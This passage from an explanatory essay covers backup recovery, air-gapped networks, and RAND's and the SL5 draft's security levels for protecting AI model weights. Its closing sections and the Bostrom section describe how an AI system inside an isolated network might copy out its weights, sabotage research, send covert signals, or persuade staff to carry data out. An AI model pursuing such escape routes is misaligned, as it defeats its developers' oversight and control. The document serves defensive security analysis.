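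Backups can also fail without any interference. If a service depends on 20 systems and each has an independent 95% chance of restoring correctly, the chance that all 20 do is only 36%. A full rehearsal would probably have revealed that Maersk had no separate backup of its domain controllers, and might have revealed that the backup index was on an ordinary server, which NotPetya infected. According to Compare the Cloud, organisations that tested their recovery did better after ransomware attacks. That finding comes from a survey commissioned by the backup vendor Veeam, and well-run organisations may be better at both testing and recovery.

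Even a perfect backup can take days to restore, and a hospital or power company may not be able to wait that long. Copying 100 terabytes at one gigabit per second takes more than nine days. Sophos found that 55% of victims recovered fully within a week and 83% within a month.

Recovery can also require replacement hardware as well as backups, and that hardware can run short. In August 2012, malware called Shamoon wiped computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Aramco said the malware had affected about 30,000 workstations but not oil production, because the production systems were on isolated networks. After 11 days, it announced that its main internal services were working again. Chris Kubecka, a consultant who later helped the company rebuild its security, told CNN in 2015 that the full recovery took about five months. She said Aramco flew employees to factories in Southeast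 Asia to buy about 50,000 hard drives.

### Copies made after the break-in

A backup may contain the intruder's malware. Most sites keep each copy for a fixed time, called the retention period, and then overwrite it. When a site discovers an intruder, it still has a copy from before the break-in only if the retention period is longer than the intruder's stay, which investigators call the dwell time.

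Kutscher gives a median dwell time, the time from break-in to detection, of 14 days for all of Mandiant's cases in 2025. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. If a site keeps backups for 90 days, in at least half of these espionage and IT worker cases every copy it has when it detects the intruder will postdate the break-in.

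A simple model gives a rough idea of how much a longer retention period helps. Suppose an intruder is equally likely to be discovered on any day, so that the chance of a stay longer than *R* days is 2^(−R/m), where *m* is the median stay. This is also the chance that a site keeping copies for *R* days has none from before the break-in:

| Retention period | Median stay of 14 days | Median stay of 122 days |
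|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 23% | 84% |
| 90 days | 1.2% | 60% |
| 180 days | 0.01% | 36% |
| 1 year | Almost zero | 13% |
| 2 years | Almost zero | 1.6% |

Ninety days is therefore usually enough against ordinary criminals, though not always. A Nevada state employee mistakenly downloaded malicious software in May, about 100 days before the state discovered the attack in August, according to the Associated Press' *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*.

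The model underestimates the probability of very long stays. It gives a ten-year stay a probability of about one in a billion, yet Velvet Ant seems to have stayed that long. Kutscher also reports stays of nearly 400 days for intruders using BRICKSTORM, malware that hides on network equipment. Mandiant's median covers only discovered intrusions. Stays may be even longer on isolated networks, where machines send no reports to security companies.

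A saboteur can also choose when to reveal the attack. Malware could read the retention period from the backup settings and stay hidden until the last clean copy has been deleted. A site can make this wait much longer at modest cost by keeping 30 daily copies and 24 monthly ones. These 54 copies go back two years, while keeping daily copies for the whole period would require 730.

### Recovering data without the old software

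A clean backup from before the break-in may be too old to be useful. A company that restored everything from a backup made 122 days ago would lose four months of orders, payments and measurements. It can avoid this by restoring only the data from the latest backup and reinstalling the software from a trusted source.

Maersk confiscated the computers it had used before the attack, bought new laptops for the recovery team and reinstalled Windows from a clean copy on the staff's machines. Restoring whole machines from a backup, by contrast, could have brought back the altered login software at Velvet Ant's target.

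The division between data and software is not always clear, because data can affect what software does. Stuxnet travelled in project files for controllers, which an engineer would naturally back up as data. A domain controller's records are also data, but they include every account and permission on the network, and an intruder may have added some. The copy from Ghana was made before Maersk's network was wiped, but not necessarily before the break-in, because the hackers had controlled the accounting program's updates since the spring. NotPetya had also collected passwords, so any passwords Maersk restored from the old records were unsafe until staff changed them.

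An intruder may also have altered the data itself, for example by raising the pressure limit in a plant's settings. Comparing an old copy with a recent one will show the change, but someone who knows the plant has to decide whether an engineer made it for a good reason.

### Stolen data

Backups limit the damage when data is destroyed, but they cannot repair damaged equipment such as centrifuges. They do not protect against theft, because restoring a file does not remove the thief's copy.

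Criminals already take advantage of this. Coveware, a Veeam company that handles ransomware cases, reports in *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) that the average ransom payment rose by 15% to $680,081 in the first quarter of 2026. It attributes the rise to groups that steal data from large companies without encrypting anything. The median payment fell by 7%, which Coveware thinks is likely partly because smaller organisations have better backups and partly because they refuse more firmly to pay when attackers have only stolen data.

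Paying the ransom does not reliably solve the problem either. According to Veeam, when police disrupted the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, investigators found that it had not intentionally deleted any victim's data since 2022, even though victims had repeatedly paid.

Offline backups can make data theft easier, because a single disk may hold everything an intruder would otherwise have to collect from many machines, and someone can carry it out of the building. Encrypting the disks prevents a thief from reading them, provided the site keeps the key elsewhere. The site also needs an offline copy of the key, because an attacker who destroys the only copy makes every backup useless.

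## Whether intelligence can replace physical access

No remote attacker, however clever, can erase a backup disk while it is unplugged and locked in a safe. The same reasoning, applied to a whole isolated network, goes like this:

1. An attacker can affect the network, or learn from it, only through something physical that crosses its boundary, such as a signal, a drive or a person.
2. The designers know every path by which such a thing can cross.
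3. An attacker outside cannot add a path.
4. Nothing that crosses on the known paths does harm, either by bringing in malicious code or commands or by taking out secrets.

If all of these premises are true, a more intelligent attacker gains nothing, because none of them depends on the attacker's intelligence. Greater intelligence can help only by exploiting a premise that was already false or by making a true one false.

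### Effects without a signal

A far more intelligent attacker would still need a path across the boundary. It might discover a physical effect that scientists do not know about and use it to cross by a path missing from the designers' list.

A more practical objection is that attackers can sometimes get what they want without touching the network. RAND (2024), in a report on protecting AI models from theft, notes that someone who cannot steal a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) could still reproduce them with enough data, computing power and know-how. Isolation cannot prevent this, and greater intelligence would presumably make it easier. The premise still holds, because nothing left the network, but the secret loses some of its value.

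### Paths nobody listed

It is much less certain that designers know every path. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a 2002 experiment in which a search program used radio waves although nobody had given it a radio. The program was meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls steadily, in this case 25,000 times a second. It could connect ten transistors in any combination through a board of electronic switches, but it had no capacitors, which normally help set an oscillator's timing.

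The program was an evolutionary algorithm. It generated circuits, scored each one on the real board, and combined and altered the best to make the next generation. Ten of its 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits did not oscillate stably but still scored well because they were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial, and an open switch supplied the very high resistance the receiver needed. The scoring rewarded any strong output, even noise, and the radio signals were steady enough to earn a good score during each two-millisecond measurement.

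Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. In one case, the oscilloscope measuring the circuit had become part of it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite extensive filtering of the mains supply.

The algorithm had no built-in knowledge of radio, so an attacker who understands physics might well find more paths of this kind. But the algorithm had direct feedback from the hardware, which an outsider lacks. Setting up a circuit, letting it settle and measuring it took about 8 milliseconds, so the algorithm could run more than 100 tests a second. An attacker who receives one answer a week on a returning USB drive would need about two years for 100 tests. The algorithm could also rewire the board, which malware on an ordinary computer cannot do.

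Simulation did not make up for the missing feedback. The researchers simulated the evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected on the board, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%. An outsider with an excellent copy of the board might therefore find a trick that works only on the copy.

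Ordinary mistakes also create unlisted paths. Many classified networks automatically test whether their data can reach the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year. It is unclear whether this figure is per network or a total for all of them.

Some attackers also know methods that defenders do not. RAND gives the example of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique for breaking ciphers. Researchers published it in the late 1980s, but IBM had discovered it by 1974, when the NSA already knew about it.

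Designers can reply that they do not need a complete list of paths if a barrier blocks a whole class of them. A shielded room weakens radio waves from copper tracks as much as those from an antenna. An unlisted path may also be too slow to carry a large file.

### Paths that other people open

An outsider who cannot plug in a cable may be able to get someone else to do it. RAND asked experts how likely different attackers were to succeed with particular methods against an average technology company with basic security. For both bribery and extortion, they roughly agreed on a chance of success of at most 20% for amateurs and opportunistic professionals, 60–80% for the most capable attackers in a group that includes crime syndicates and insiders, and over 80% for the top operations of the most capable states.

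These scores are opinions, and an attempt counted as successful if it brought the attacker any closer to the weights. The attackers differed in money, staff and infrastructure as well as skill, so the scores do not isolate the effect of intelligence. Still, they suggest that a remote attacker with enough resources can often obtain borrowed access.

A more intelligent attacker might earn or steal those resources. RAND points out that capable attackers can anonymously hire local criminals to break into a poorly guarded building, which would give them direct access. The assumption that a smarter attacker has no more direct access than a less intelligent one therefore holds only if the attacker cannot buy it.

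An attacker can also buy a supplier. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in its products. Customers then brought the weakened machines into their secure rooms themselves.

Attackers can also get in without recruiting anyone, by disrupting a service the organisation depends on and waiting for staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network while trying to restore the service. This requires predicting how people will behave in an emergency, which greater intelligence could improve. RAND's highest security level therefore calls for staff to refuse such connections even if a critical system stays down.

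Persuasion is harder to rule out. AI systems already out-argue elite debaters in text, though nobody has shown that they can use this skill to recruit an insider. The best defence is still to give few people access and never let them work alone.

### Data that is harmless one piece at a time

A valid message can pass a guard and still do harm, and messages that are harmless individually can do harm in combination. For example, someone who asks an AI model enough questions can use the answers to train an imitation of it, a process called distillation, even though no single answer reveals enough to copy the model.

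*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers, warns of a similar attack on the chips that run AI models. The attacker extracts data by combining operations that the system allows individually. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

Data brought into an isolated network is no easier to certify as safe than data leaving it. An AI developer needs large amounts of outside data, some of which an attacker may have altered to change how a model behaves. Thiergart and colleagues require developers to quarantine this data until it has passed automated checks and human review, but they concede that the best available checks are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

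Where very simple messages are not enough, a site whose secrets are large can limit the total data that leaves. This works even if nobody can tell which messages are part of a theft.

### Bostrom and the case for physical limits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether people could confine an AI system far more intelligent than themselves. He suggested surrounding it with metal mesh to block radio signals, and remarked that designers might easily have overlooked this precaution. A system without a transmitter might still produce radio waves by moving the electrons in its circuits in particular patterns.

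Bostrom also thought that the system might persuade the people guarding it to let it out. He thought confinement had some use, but regarded limits on what an AI system can do as temporary and supplementary at best.

Some security engineers put more trust in physical limits, and their arguments do not depend on the attacker's intelligence. Stevens built his data diode on the principle that a signal cannot return if there is no fibre to carry it. Thiergart and colleagues argue that a hardware limit on outbound data can prevent the theft of a model's weights even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attempt.

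The experts RAND interviewed were similarly divided, although they were considering human attackers. Some thought that measures designed against crime syndicates and insiders would stop everyone. Others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder the top operations of the most capable states.

Bostrom's position and the engineers' are compatible. Physics limits what anyone can do with a given path, but designers can know those limits and still miss a path. Bostrom's example concerns a system inside the box, which can experiment on its own circuits much as the evolutionary algorithm did, so the argument is weaker for an attacker who has to work from outside.

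### Security levels for AI model weights

AI developers now face this question in practice, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. RAND proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption and access controls |
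| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Storage only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult, output quotas, or an isolated network |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Separate storage with a hardware limit on output, for example 5% of the weights' size a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof hardware that runs the model but cannot output its weights |

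At SL5, several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network. Staff encrypt it and carry it out on media that can hold at most a hundredth of the weights. At most 50 gigabytes may leave each month, including discs and paper documents. Staff also remove or disable wireless parts and USB ports, and nobody works on the system alone. RAND wrote in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

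At 50 gigabytes a month, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 20 months, but the thief may not need all of it. RAND notes that a model can perform decently with 4 bits per weight, and that perhaps a quarter of the weights would provide dangerous capabilities. If the developer stores each weight as 16 bits, these two reductions would shrink the terabyte to 62.5 gigabytes, which the thief could extract in under six weeks.

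The thief would still have to get every transfer past the reviewers. SL4's example limit, which SL5 keeps for network connections, is stricter for a model of this size. It would allow 50 gigabytes a year, so the same theft over a network would take 15 months.

A bandwidth limit caps how much data can leave a network, but a more intelligent attacker might need less data by finding better ways to compress a model or choosing its most useful parts. RAND recommends setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, and accepts that the approach may fail if much smaller models become dangerous. Its experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work.

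### What developers and institutes have done since

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its models' weights, as part of stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Because weights are large, stealing them over a restricted connection takes longer and is easier to notice. The systems are still connected to a network, so the limits fall well short of SL5's isolation.

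According to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept model weights on their own laptops, which even SL2 forbids.

Nevo, an author of the RAND report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or security plan allows a developer both to use frontier AI fully and to defend it against the most capable states. Nevo criticises the second version of Google DeepMind's safety framework for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and the second version of OpenAI's for committing to no concrete security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

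Nevo wants the US government to start with small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them, then build full-scale SL5 data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed plan so far. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit that produced it, wants AI developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The acknowledgements include security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, though this does not imply their endorsement. The threat model is attackers equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation.

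Under the draft, the developer's whole research network has no connection to outside networks. The weights sit in smaller enclaves within it. Each enclave is in a single building and has a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers go by hand on encrypted media. A developer can stay within the limit by processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need, such as a model's answer without the intermediate reasoning.

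The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, and Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls where this is not so. They give no figure for the limit because it depends on the model's size and the minimum time the developer wants a theft to take. The limit could also make it impossible to train one model across several sites, though they speculate that staff could carry updates between sites once a day instead.

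The research network may span several cities, with encrypted links between them. These links cross territory the developer does not control, so their separation depends on encryption instead of an air gap. The draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link, in case one has a flaw. It still leaves open whether long-distance links can be secure against states.

Bandwidth limits offer almost no protection for the ideas behind a model because an employee can remember a training method, unlike a terabyte of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that these ideas are spread across code, documents and people's knowledge, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

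### A system that already runs inside

An AI model running inside an isolated network does not first have to get code into it, as an outside thief does, because the developer has already installed the model. The model may also be able to observe the surrounding machines directly. If it tried to copy itself elsewhere, the air gap would hinder only its communication with the outside. If it tried to sabotage the developer's research, the air gap might not hinder it at all.

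Thiergart and colleagues treat AI models that are compromised or pursue goals their developers did not intend as a distinct kind of insider. Their first draft contains no measures specifically against such models, but they say the defences needed against them overlap substantially with those against states.

The bandwidth limit is one such defence, because a link carries the same number of bits whoever sends them. A model trying to copy out its own weights would face the same delay as a thief. On most of the covert channels researchers have measured, sending a terabyte would take centuries.

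A model may not need to move its weights out of an isolated network. People run it for its answers, so it already has a permitted way to send data out. It could use those answers to give misleading advice or to persuade a reader to carry something across the gap. A limit of 50 gigabytes a month on outgoing data would still allow more than 16 million messages of 3,000 characters.

A model inside could also get some of the feedback that made the evolved radio possible. For example, it might change its workload and read the temperature sensors to test how its activity affects nearby hardware. But it would need a reply to know whether a receiver outside had picked up a signal, so restricting incoming data also makes an outward channel harder to develop.

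RAND recommends testing isolation from the inside at SL4 and above. The developer places software alongside the weights to try to copy itself and contact the internet, and a team of people searches for other ways out. This is a more demanding test than attacking from outside, but it can find only the routes that the testers or their software try.
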